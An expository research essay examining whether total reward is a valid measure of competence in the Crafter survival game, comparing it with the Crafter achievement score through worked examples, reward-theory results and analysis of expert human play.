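# Is return a valid measure of competence in sparse-reward open-world tasks?

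## Return, achievements and competence in open-world games

In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that researchers use to test learning programs, several recent programs collect more reward than expert human players. Most of these programs still have a lower achievement score than those players, and the game's designer recommends that score for reporting results.

*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reported the first program to pass the experts' reward within one million steps of play. It earned 67.4% of the maximum reward, against 65.0% for the experts, but its achievement score was only 27.9%, against their 50.5%. A program trained for ten million steps in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) is an exception to this pattern, because it beats the experts on both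 measures. Even so, it mines a diamond, the end of the game's longest chain of tasks, in only 0.5% of episodes, against 12% for the experts. Total reward is one of several measures of what a program can do in such a game, and its validity depends on what it counts.

### Agents, rewards and return

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step of a game, the agent observes the game's state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent receives more reward. An episode is one play of the game, from a fresh start until the player dies or time runs out.

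Return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, averaged over episodes. Authors often divide it by the largest sum the game allows and report the result as a percentage. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the usual practice of training an agent for a fixed number of steps and then reporting its average return over the last several episodes.

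The quantity that an agent maximises during training is usually a little different. It is the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.37 if it arrives 100 steps from now, and about 0.002 if it arrives 600 steps from now. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here, and notes that researchers commonly use γ = 0.99 on simulated control tasks evaluated over 1,000 steps.

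Researchers accept this mismatch because training works better with it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a lower discount factor generally gives much more stable results with neural networks, even when the task involves no discounting. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) evaluated agents by undiscounted return and found that the best discount factor for estimating future reward was always below 1. But *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) shows that in environments where an agent can keep revisiting the same state, a policy's discounted return may improve without any improvement in its total reward, however close γ is to 1. An agent's undiscounted return can therefore be disappointing partly because the agent learned to maximise discounted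 return instead. From here on, "return" without an adjective means the undiscounted sum.

### Crafter's rules and reward

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a small, fast game similar to Minecraft. Every episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent sees a picture of its surroundings, four cells to either side and three cells up and down, with its inventory underneath. It chooses from 17 actions.

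Much of the game is staying alive. Food, water and rest levels fall over time, and the player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes and sleeping. When any of the three reaches zero, the player begins to lose health, which has a maximum of nine points. Zombies on the grass and skeletons in the caves also reduce health. Health recovers as long as the player is not hungry, thirsty or tired. At night, visibility drops and more zombies appear, so a player who wants to sleep needs a shelter, such as a cave. The episode ends when health reaches zero, when the player walks into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

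An achievement is a named milestone that the environment records. Crafter has 22:

- collecting a drink, a sapling, wood, stone, coal, iron and a diamond
- placing a table, a plant, a stone and a furnace
- making a pickaxe and a sword in each of wood, stone and iron
- eating a cow and eating a ripe plant
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton
- waking up after sleep.

Some of these achievements stand alone, such as drinking from a lake, which a player can do in the first minute. Others form chains, the longest of which leads to the diamond. The player needs wood and a table to make a wood pickaxe, which is needed to mine stone. Stone goes into both a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and the stone pickaxe is needed to mine iron. The player can then make an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron while standing near both the table and the furnace, and use it to mine a diamond. This path includes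 nine other achievements, so an agent that holds a diamond has unlocked at least ten of the 22. Eating a ripe plant involves only a short chain, but it is hard because a sapling can take many hundreds of steps to ripen and monsters may destroy it first.

The agent receives a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks an achievement in an episode. A second piece of wood gives no reward, and the first diamond gives the same +1 as the first piece of wood. The agent also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained, with no separate penalty for dying. Since gains and losses cancel and health is capped at nine, changes in health can reduce an episode's total by at most 0.9. As Hafner points out, rounding that total up to a whole number therefore gives the number of achievements. For example, a total of 13.1 means that the agent unlocked fourteen achievements and died.

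### Success rates and the Crafter score

The success rate of an achievement is the share of episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. A table of 22 success rates shows an agent's achievement breadth, meaning how many different achievements it unlocks, and depth, meaning how far along a chain of prerequisites it gets. An agent that drinks, sleeps, eats cows and plants saplings has some breadth but almost no depth.

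Most papers summarise the table in one number, usually the return or the Crafter score. Leaving health aside, the return as a percentage of the maximum is the ordinary average of the 22 rates, as Dedieu and colleagues explain. The Crafter score is a geometric mean of the rates, with an offset of one so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero. In a geometric mean, a small rise from a low rate counts for more than the same rise from a high one. Hafner intended mining a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none to count as progress, and collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% to count for very little. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) notes that achieving something new in 1% of episodes adds more to the score than raising an old achievement from 90% to 100%. Raising the old achievement adds ten times as much to the return as the new one does.

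Comparisons with people are complicated because the published figures cover different stages of learning. Under Hafner's protocol an agent gets one million steps, and its success rates cover every training episode, including early ones when it has learned little. The returns in the same paper cover only the last 100,000 steps. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports a return from the final 50,000 steps beside a cumulative score. The human figures come from 100 games that five experts recorded after being allowed several hours of practice. Some of the gap between a high return and a low score may therefore come from the choice of episodes rather than the kind of average. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Burchi and Timofte give success rates from 256 evaluation episodes after training, and two older agents in their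 comparison still beat the experts on return but not on score.

### Craftax, NetHack and Minecraft

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster. They called this near-copy Craftax-Classic, and both Dedieu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used it. The full Craftax game is much larger, with nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. Harder achievements earn more reward.

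NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. The player descends through more than 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, then has to escape with it and offer it to a god. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned NetHack into a research environment and suggested the game's points as an interim measure of progress.

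Crafter is based on Minecraft, a three-dimensional game with randomly generated worlds that the player can dig up and rebuild. In 2021 Hafner gave several reasons for making a simpler game, including the lack of an agreed metric for evaluating Minecraft agents.

### What "sparse" means

A reward is sparse when most steps bring none. In Crafter, at most 22 steps in an episode can carry an achievement reward. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent, with a median length of 632 steps. In an episode of that length, even a perfect player would receive an achievement reward on only about one step in 29. The health reward arrives more often, and *CLAW* (2026) calls it a "small dense signal", but it doesn't show whether the agent has made tools or collected ore.

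Sparseness is a matter of degree, and researchers disagree about where these games fall. Hafner calls Crafter's reward sparse. Craftax has a similar reward with more achievements, and Matthews and colleagues tested three methods on it that add an intrinsic reward, a bonus the learning algorithm gives itself, for example for reaching unfamiliar states. Over a billion steps, none of the three did better than the same kind of agent without a bonus, and one did clearly worse. Matthews and colleagues hypothesized that Craftax's reward was "dense enough" for ordinary learning. That fits the easy achievements, most of which agents mastered quickly, better than it fits the upper part of the game, where no agent made any progress with or without a bonus, since a reward can be plentiful near the start of a chain of achievements and very rare near its end.

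### Three questions about return

People use return to train agents, to rank them, and to state how good a single agent is. They often present evidence that return works for one of these purposes as if it covered the others.

Naderi and colleagues trained an agent on Craftax-Classic for ten billion steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm). It learned the whole technology tree and mined a diamond in 35% of episodes, but 69% of episodes ended with the agent in lava. They attribute this to discounting. Once an agent has collected nearly everything, health is the only reward left, and it must lose a health point before it can regain one. Without discounting, the loss of 0.1 and the later gain of 0.1 would cancel, but discounting gives the earlier loss more weight, so staying alive has a negative expected value. Lava in this version ends the episode without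 a penalty. The explanation is plausible because the agent's estimate of future reward was below zero in 72% of the states just before the lava. A reward can therefore be good enough to teach the technology tree and still give a higher expected return for ending the episode than for continuing it.

Ranking agents requires less of a measure, which only has to give the better agent the higher number. Hafner wrote that return and score generally rise together, but warned that an agent of limited capacity may raise its return by perfecting easy tasks and ignoring hard ones. Two agents can then rank in one order by return and the opposite order by score, which is a ranking reversal. How often this happens is an empirical question, and a few reversals between nearly equal agents would be tolerable.

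The size of a return is the hardest thing to interpret. Matthews and colleagues describe Craftax-Classic as solved by a PPO agent that reached 90% of the maximum return after a billion steps. An agent that unlocked 20 achievements in every episode but never mined a diamond or ate a ripe plant would reach 91%. Those two achievements were the hardest for Naderi and colleagues' agent. Return can be even less informative in NetHack, where expert players can win while keeping their points low.

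### Construct validity

In psychology and educational testing, construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the ability it is said to measure. The written part of a driving test, for example, has exact marks that any two examiners will agree on, and it is a valid measure of whether somebody knows the rules of the road. But it is a poor measure of whether they can drive, because a candidate can answer every question correctly without ever having steered a car.

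Return is an exact count of the reward an agent collected. Its validity is in doubt when researchers treat it as a measure of competence, which here means reliably doing what the environment makes difficult. Return is then a proxy, a quantity that they optimise or measure in place of what they care about. In Crafter, return gives full credit for reliability but no credit for difficulty beyond the reward for the steps that a hard achievement requires.

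The Crafter score is also a proxy, so return should not be judged against it as if it were true ability. It gives considerable credit for an achievement that an agent manages in only one episode in a hundred, even though such performance is unreliable. It also bases difficulty on the agent's own success rate, so any achievement the agent rarely manages counts as hard for that agent. Burchi and Timofte's agent scores higher than the experts but mines far fewer diamonds.

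## When return and achievement depth must rank agents differently

Return and the Crafter score combine the same 22 success rates in different ways. Arithmetic on a few invented agents is enough to work out when the two measures must agree and when they can rank agents differently. One of these agents mines a diamond in every episode and still comes last on both measures.

### The two formulas

Write p₁ to p₂₂ for the success rates as fractions between 0 and 1, and w₁ to w₂₂ for the rewards that the achievements earn. The expected return is

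R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₂p₂₂ + h

where h is the small contribution from health, somewhere between −0.9 and 0. In Crafter every w is 1, so R is the average number of achievements per episode plus h. The formula holds even though some achievements depend on others, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

Hafner defines the score with the same rates as percentages, so that s₁ = 100p₁ and so on, and with N = 22:

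S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

To compute the score, one adds 1 to each of the 22 percentages, averages the natural logarithms of the results, takes the exponential of that average and subtracts 1. The added 1 is one percentage point. If the rates were entered as fractions, it would stand for a hundred percentage points, and the score would behave much like an ordinary average.

Both formulas rise when any success rate rises and the others stay the same. Leaving health aside, an agent that is at least as good as another on all 22 achievements and better on at least one therefore ranks higher on both measures. The rankings can differ only if each agent is better than the other on some achievement. Both measures also give the top rank to an agent that unlocks every achievement in every episode.

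A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so the score can't exceed the average success rate and equals it only when all 22 rates are the same. An agent with a high return and a low score over the same episodes must have very uneven success rates.

The formulas for return and the score S differ most in how they treat small improvements, which can be seen by applying them to Hafner's example of diamonds and wood. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds 0.01 to the return and multiplies 1 + S by 2^(1/22), or about 1.032. Raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the return but multiplies 1 + S by only (96/91)^(1/22), or about 1.002. In general, an extra percentage point on any achievement adds 0.01 to the return, but its effect on the logarithm of 1 + S is proportional to 1/(1 + sᵢ). A point gained at a rate of 1% therefore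 counts about 45 times as much towards the score as a point gained at 90%. An agent that gives up its 1% success rate on diamonds to go from 90% to 95% on wood gains 0.04 in return and loses about 3% of 1 + S.

### A worked reversal

Agent A unlocks the same 12 of 22 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the others. It drinks, eats a cow, sleeps and wakes up, defeats a zombie, collects and plants a sapling, collects wood, places a table, makes a wood pickaxe and a wood sword, and collects and places a stone. Agent B unlocks all 22 achievements in half of its episodes and none in the other half.

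A has a return of 12 and B has a return of 11. Health can't change this order, because it lowers A's return by at most 0.9, to 11.1. But A's score is 101^(12/22) − 1, which is about 11.4, and B's score is 50.

The rankings reverse over a range of success rates, not only when B succeeds half the time. If an agent unlocks everything in a share q of its episodes and nothing in the rest, its return is 22q and its score is 100q. It passes A on score once q is above 11.4%, but on return only above 54.5%, so the two rankings conflict between those values. Near the bottom of that range, score looks like the worse guide, since it ranks an agent that achieves nothing in 88% of its episodes above one that never fails at twelve tasks. Return looks worse near the top, where an agent that completes every task in 54% of its episodes ranks below one that has never made a stone pickaxe. The two measures also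 ranked a pair of real agents, PPO and Rainbow, in opposite orders in Hafner's first results.

Neither measure records depth directly. An agent that took the shortest route to a diamond in every episode, and unlocked only the ten achievements on that route, would have a return of 10 and a score of about 7.1, below both A and B on both measures. Someone who cared mainly about how far an agent gets along the longest chain would rank it first. It does badly because it skips twelve achievements, which lowers both measures, and neither gives extra credit for reaching the end of the chain.

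### Two specialists and a coin

The score can also rise when an agent only varies what it does between episodes. In a simplified case where no achievement depends on any other, one specialist always unlocks eleven achievements and never the other eleven, and a second specialist does the reverse. Each has a return of 11 and a score of 101^(1/2) − 1, or about 9. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to decide which specialist to play as has a 50% success rate on every achievement, so its score is 50. Its return is still 11, and none of its episodes contains more achievements or goes deeper than the specialists' episodes.

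Crafter's achievements can't be split evenly between two specialists, because fourteen of the 22 require wood, but an uneven split also makes return and score rank agents differently. Going by the recipes alone, a forager could master the eight achievements that need no wood, and a toolmaker could master the other fourteen. The forager would have a return of 8 and a score of about 4.4, and the toolmaker a return of 14 and a score of about 17.9. An agent that behaved like the forager in a random half of its episodes and like the toolmaker in the rest would have a return of 11 and a score of 50, which is a lower return than the toolmaker's but nearly three times its score.

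The even split is enough to prove that no reward has the score as its expected value. Under any rule that assigns a number to each episode, even one that uses everything that happened in the episode, the coin-tossing agent's average is halfway between the specialists' averages, because it plays as each specialist half the time. If the rule's average always equalled the score, the coin-tossing agent would score about 9, but it actually scores 50.

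The same example shows that no reward can even rank agents in the same order as the score. The coin-tossing agent's expected return is the average of the two specialists' expected returns, so it can't be higher than both, but the agent scores higher than both specialists.

This agent arguably deserves its 50, because it has learned two sets of skills and each specialist has learned only one. But if competence means what an agent gets done in a single episode, the coin adds nothing. The score is closer to a measure of repertoire, especially under Hafner's protocol, which computes success rates over all training episodes. A program that spent half of its training episodes on eleven achievements and the other half on the remaining eleven would also score 50, even if it had forgotten the earlier skills by the end. Hafner regards counting all episodes as useful for agents that learn from intrinsic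 reward alone, because they may stop performing a task after succeeding at it a few times. But Hafner scores each training run separately before averaging, so two runs that specialise in different things don't count as one versatile agent.

### Reward weights as exchange rates

The ratio between two weights in the return formula is an exchange rate between achievements. With equal weights, a one-point rise in the percentage of episodes with a diamond offsets a one-point drop in the percentage with wood. Prerequisites slightly reduce this effect, because an agent that reaches a diamond also collects the nine rewards along the way. But agent A collects just as many rewards without going near the caves.

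Changing the reward for one achievement can reverse a whole ranking. The table compares the three invented agents under Crafter's own reward schedule and under one where the diamond earns 5 and everything else still earns 1. It excludes the health reward.

| Agent | Episodes with a diamond | Return | Return if a diamond earns 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the same twelve achievements every time | 0% | 12 | 12 | 11.4 |
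| B: everything or nothing | 50% | 11 | 13 | 50 |
| Miner: the shortest route to a diamond | 100% | 10 | 14 | 7.1 |

Each agent's behavior stays the same, but the ranking by return depends on the diamond reward. Below 3, the order is A, B, miner. At exactly 3, all three agents tie at 12, and above 3 the order reverses.

When return is a weighted sum of achievements and two agents are each better at a different one, a large enough reward for either achievement puts the agent that is better at it ahead. The order stays the same under every choice of positive rewards only when one agent is at least as good as the other at every achievement.

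No single list of weights can be proportional to difficulty in every sense, because difficulty depends on how it is measured and on who is playing. The diamond should earn far more than a ripe plant if difficulty means the length of the chain, but the plant should also earn a great deal if waiting time and danger to the sapling count. Difficulty also differs between agents. In Hafner's results, an agent that pressed buttons at random woke up after sleep in 93.6% of episodes, while RND, an agent trained only to seek unfamiliar observations, did so in 7.8%.

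In a poster on the benchmark, Hafner recommends the geometric mean because it is useful for tasks of different difficulty, even when the difficulties aren't known in advance. The geometric mean still has exchange rates, but they differ from agent to agent. One more percentage point of success at waking up would count about eleven times as much for RND as for the random agent.

### Which goals a reward can express

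The coin-toss proof concerns one particular measure. Several theoretical papers ask more generally which goals a designer can express through a reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can always write a Markov reward that leads a learning agent to carry out a given task. Such a reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on anything earlier. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each form, the paper proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward.

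One of their examples is a grid in which Bob should always move in the same direction. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all others, because the state holds only Bob's position, so the reward can't depend on which way he moved before. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and Bob should use each action in exactly one state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal.

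Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, in reasonable computing time. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Crafter's reward already avoids this limit. Crafter rewards an agent only the first time it unlocks an achievement in an episode, so the reward depends on the past, and the image the agent sees doesn't list what it has unlocked. The environment keeps that list, and the reward is Markov if the state includes it. But adding more history to the state can't help with the Crafter score, because the coin-toss proof already allows the reward to depend on the entire episode.

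They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward schedule that expresses a designer's intentions on ordinary Crafter maps might therefore fail to do so on maps where, say, iron is scarce.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) asks what a goal must be like for some reward to capture it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. The paper represents a goal as preferences between lotteries whose prizes are complete histories of what an agent observed and did. It proves that a Markov reward, with a suitable discount factor for each step, captures the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

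Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of lotteries, they must not form cycles, and if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it. Under the fourth axiom, Independence, somebody who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Without discounting, it requires indifference about which of two equally likely histories gets an extra step at the beginning, even if one history is much better than the other.

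The Crafter score violates Independence. The two equal specialists each score about 9, so under Independence, swapping one for the other in half of all episodes should make no difference. But if an agent always plays as the first specialist, that swap turns it into the coin-tossing agent and raises its score to 50. Whether this counts against the score depends on its purpose. Independence is a sensible requirement for somebody who wants each episode to go well, but much less so for somebody who wants to know the range of what an agent has learned, since a new skill is then worth most where the agent has no similar skill.

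The theorem supports the form of return as a measure, because anyone whose preferences between episodes satisfy the axioms can express them as a sum of rewards. It does not justify any particular weights. Bowling and colleagues show that the reward for a given goal is unique apart from its scale, so one can double every reward without changing the goal, but not the diamond's alone. Crafter's equal weights express a goal in which every new achievement is worth the same. A person who would trade three saplings for a diamond has a different goal and needs a different reward.

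Reliability raises a similar difficulty. An agent that unlocks exactly eleven achievements every time has the same average return as B, which unlocks either 22 or none. Someone who values reliability might subtract a penalty for the variance of the return. Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses another 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, the best choice is the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. Because this choice depends on the earlier outcome, no Markov reward on the original state has it as its best policy, although recording that outcome in the state solves the problem in this case. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers risk-sensitive tasks like this one and tasks with several objectives.

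*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) studies a family of goals closely related to the Crafter score. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Ordinary return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The goals in the paper instead maximise a concave function of the frequencies, or equivalently minimise a convex one. Examples include imitating an expert and visiting states as evenly as possible. A function is concave if its value for a mixture is at least the average of its values for the parts. The Crafter score is concave in the success rates, and each success rate is a sum of such frequencies if the state includes the list of unlocked achievements. The match is not exact, because the paper's theorems concern tasks that continue indefinitely and Crafter is played in episodes.

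They show that some goals in this family have no fixed reward with the same set of best policies. This is because every fixed reward has at least one best policy that doesn't randomise, while for some convex goals every best policy must randomise. For example, if an agent can master only one set of eleven per episode, equal rewards leave the specialists and the coin-tossing agent tied at 11, and no other fixed reward puts the coin-tossing agent strictly ahead of both specialists.

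Zahavy and colleagues change the reward during training. In each round, their method sets new rewards based on the average behaviour so far, and an ordinary learning algorithm then maximises them. Applied to the logarithm of 1 + S, the method would make the reward for each achievement proportional to 1/(1 + sᵢ), where sᵢ is the success rate so far. Suppose the agent masters the first eleven achievements in the first round. The other eleven then carry 101 times the reward, so the agent switches to them, and over many rounds it alternates between the two sets until the average success rates settle near 50%. The method's guarantee applies to the average of all these policies, which in this example is the coin-tossing agent again, so training for the score would maximise it without making any episode deeper.

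### When improving a proxy is safe

If return is a proxy for something else, raising it might make things worse. Reward hacking usually means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into those where the reward is flawed and those where the agent exploits a bug or gap in the environment, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Agent A exploits no bug and does nothing that would surprise Crafter's designer, so if its behaviour is a failure at all, the cause is the reward.

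Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that doesn't mention intentions. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of agents in opposite orders, so that moving from one agent to the other is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable. Crafter's equal schedule and the schedule with a diamond worth 5 are hackable because they rank A and the miner in opposite orders.

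Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs of rewards are very rare. If the set contains every policy, including those that act partly at random, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them ranks all policies as equal. The argument is simplest for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and keep to it. Suppose two rewards never contradict each other and neither ranks all policies as equal. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two in varying proportions gives a scale, and under each reward every other policy has the same value as some point on it. If a policy's two points differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. The two points must therefore be the same for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies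 identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory, and to sets limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

The result is different for a finite list of policies. For any reward, there is another reward that ranks the policies differently but never contradicts the first, for instance by treating two of them as equal. A table of published results is a finite list, so return might be safe for ranking the agents in it, but this isn't guaranteed, and adding a new agent could make it unsafe.

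Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans three rooms to show how inaccurate a simplified reward can safely be. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each with 1 is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, it is not safe, because the robot would get more reward for cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5 together) than for cleaning the third (worth 3).

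With 22 achievements, the tolerance is much smaller. Suppose each of the twelve achievements A unlocks is worth 1, and each of the ten it never unlocks is worth x. A miner that also makes a stone sword unlocks four of A's achievements and seven of the harder ones. Under equal rewards the miner earns 11 and A earns 12, but the miner's true value is 4 + 7x, which exceeds 12 when x is above 8/7, or about 1.14. Equal weights can therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order even if a hard achievement is worth only 15% more than an easy one.

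These statements describe what can happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never produce either policy. They also note that a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true value is often harmless, because an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their results cover only finite environments and Markov rewards. The score is not a reward, so the evidence that it conflicts with return is the worked example, not their theorem.

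### If the reward defines the task

A defender of return can reject the assumption, made so far, that return is an imperfect proxy for competence. On this view, the reward defines the task in reinforcement learning, and being competent at the task means collecting the reward. Agent A is then better at Crafter than B, and making diamonds count for more would change the task.

The view that return measures competence is close to the foundations of the field. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts the reward hypothesis and likens agents that learn to maximise reward effectively to intelligent agents, though it calls for a more thorough philosophical treatment. Bowling and colleagues combine the hypothesis with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, these imply that building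 a successful reinforcement learning agent would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Crafter also gives this view some direct support. Hafner's poster says the goal of the game is to unlock 22 achievements per episode, and return counts exactly those, whereas the score can rise without any episode improving.

If a researcher's goal is to unlock as many different achievements as possible per episode, with no preference among them, then return is the correct measure and the score is a distraction. But there are good reasons to doubt that this is the goal in practice.

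Hafner, who designed Crafter, supplied the reward for agents to learn from rather than as a definition of the task, and he recommends the score for reporting results. Abel and colleagues distinguish rewards that define a task from rewards that provide "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn it. In Crafter, the reward for collecting wood may be valuable mainly because it leads an agent toward tools and ore. Earning that reward does not show that the agent can make tools or mine ore.

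The stated goal also does not determine how to rank imperfect agents. Unlocking all 22 achievements is the best possible result under Crafter's rewards, under a schedule with a valuable diamond and under the score, so the three measures disagree only about agents that fall short. Abel and colleagues make the same objection to defining a task by its best policy alone. In a grid with a goal and a fire, such a definition does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stays where it started. Since no published agent plays Crafter perfectly, the goal does not settle any of the comparisons between them.

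Defining competence as return also means that a higher return can no longer be evidence of greater competence, because the two are the same thing. Hafner makes the larger claim that a method that does well in Crafter has a high chance of handling the challenges of other environments. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that a definition can't establish.

The definition is even harder to apply in comparisons with people, because it only makes sense for players who are pursuing the reward. Hafner gave the human experts the game's instructions but doesn't describe asking them to maximise total reward. If some of them preferred looking for diamonds to planting saplings, their lower return partly reflects what they chose to do.

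## What the records of expert human players show

Hafner reports how often five human experts unlocked each of Crafter's 22 achievements, but not what the experts were aiming for. Most claims that an agent is better or worse than people at Crafter are based on these figures. The experts got further along the longest chain of achievements than most agents do, though not reliably, and they often didn't collect easy rewards.

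### The hundred games

After several hours of practice, the experts recorded 100 games between them, playing with a keyboard through a graphical interface. In five of those games they unlocked all 22 achievements. Hafner reports a score of 50.5 ± 6.8% and a return of 14.3 ± 2.3, which is 65% of the maximum of 22.

Agents' scores are averages over separate training runs. To score people in a similar way, Hafner randomly split the 100 games into five groups of 20 and averaged the five scores. Pooling all the games gives a score of about 52. The average over small groups is lower because a group may include no games with a rare achievement. The experts ate a ripe plant in only 8 games, so a random group of 20 has roughly a one in six chance of including none of those games. Having none rather than two lowers a group's value of 1 + S by about 10%, if everything else is the same.

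The published return is slightly too high to fit the table of success rates, which add up to 13.9 achievements per game. Over a whole game, changes in health can lower the total but can't raise it, so the average return should be at most 13.9, or about 13.0 if every game ended in death. Hafner doesn't explain the difference. Rounding isn't the reason, because rounding each game's total up to a whole number would give an average of exactly 13.9. If the table is right, the experts' return was between 59% and 63% of the maximum, and agents have passed it by more than the published figures suggest.

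### Claims of superhuman return

Two agents have passed the experts' published return after one million steps of play. Both learn partly by playing inside a model of the game that they build from experience. Dedieu and colleagues described the first in 2025. Kim and colleagues built on it in 2026 with ITC, a method that identifies which objects persist from one frame to the next. This makes simulated creatures less likely to vanish or duplicate.

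| Player | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five human experts | 65.0 ± 10.5% | 50.5 ± 6.8% |
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent | 67.42 ± 0.55% | 27.91 ± 0.63% |
| Kim and colleagues' agent | 72.46 ± 0.45% | 35.60 ± 0.92% |

The 2025 agent earns a reward of about 14.8 per episode and the 2026 agent about 15.9, compared with 14.3 for the experts. This puts the agents ahead by about half an achievement and 1.6 achievements, respectively. Dedieu and colleagues themselves wrote that they had achieved "superhuman reward" with a score "significantly below that of a human expert".

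Kim and colleagues confirmed the result on return. When they ran the 2025 agent with their own code, it reached a return of 68.1% and a score of 24.9%. They used the faster of its two variants because the slower one took too much compute to train.

Dedieu and colleagues call their agent the first to surpass human-level reward, but this is true only among agents with little training. A year earlier, Matthews and colleagues had reached 90% of the maximum return with an agent that played for a billion steps. They estimate that people play at about five steps per second, so a billion steps would take a person more than six years without a break. At the same speed, one million steps would take about 56 hours, still far more than the several hours the experts had practiced. But the experts also had written instructions and already knew that pickaxes break stone.

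The score gap is not permanent either. Burchi and Timofte's agent, with a budget of ten million steps, reached a score of 58.1%.

### Rewards the experts left uncollected

In every recorded game, the experts collected wood, placed a table, made a wood pickaxe and mined stone. After that, they passed up many rewards that seem to have been within reach.

The expert players collected a sapling in 67 of 100 games but planted one in only 24, although planting takes a single action and earns the same reward as a diamond. They made a wood sword in 45 games, even though they gathered wood and placed a table, which the sword requires, in all 100. They made a stone sword in 78, so in at least 33 games they made a stone sword without ever making a wooden one. Skipping the wooden sword forfeits a reward, but it is sensible play because the recipe for a stone sword doesn't include a wooden one and a player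 gains little from carrying both.

The experts mined iron in 53 games and placed a furnace in 32, so in at least 21 games they had iron but never built the furnace they needed to use it. These figures are harder to interpret because some of the players may have died first or run short of stone, and others may have been exploring.

Some of these rates have little to do with skill, as a comparison with Hafner's random agent shows. The random agent placed a plant in 44.6% of its episodes and woke up after sleep in 93.6%, while the experts did these things in 24% and 73% of their games. The experts' lower rates probably reflect different priorities, although forgetfulness or early deaths could also have contributed. The five complete games show that at least one player knew the whole list and could finish it.

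Easy rewards account for only part of what the experts missed. On average they fell 8.1 achievements short of the maximum:

- About 2.6 of these were collecting a sapling, planting it, making a wood sword, placing a furnace and waking up.
- About 4.5 were the harder achievements: mining iron, making the two iron tools, defeating a skeleton, mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant.
- The remaining 1.0 or so came from occasional failures at tasks that the experts usually completed.

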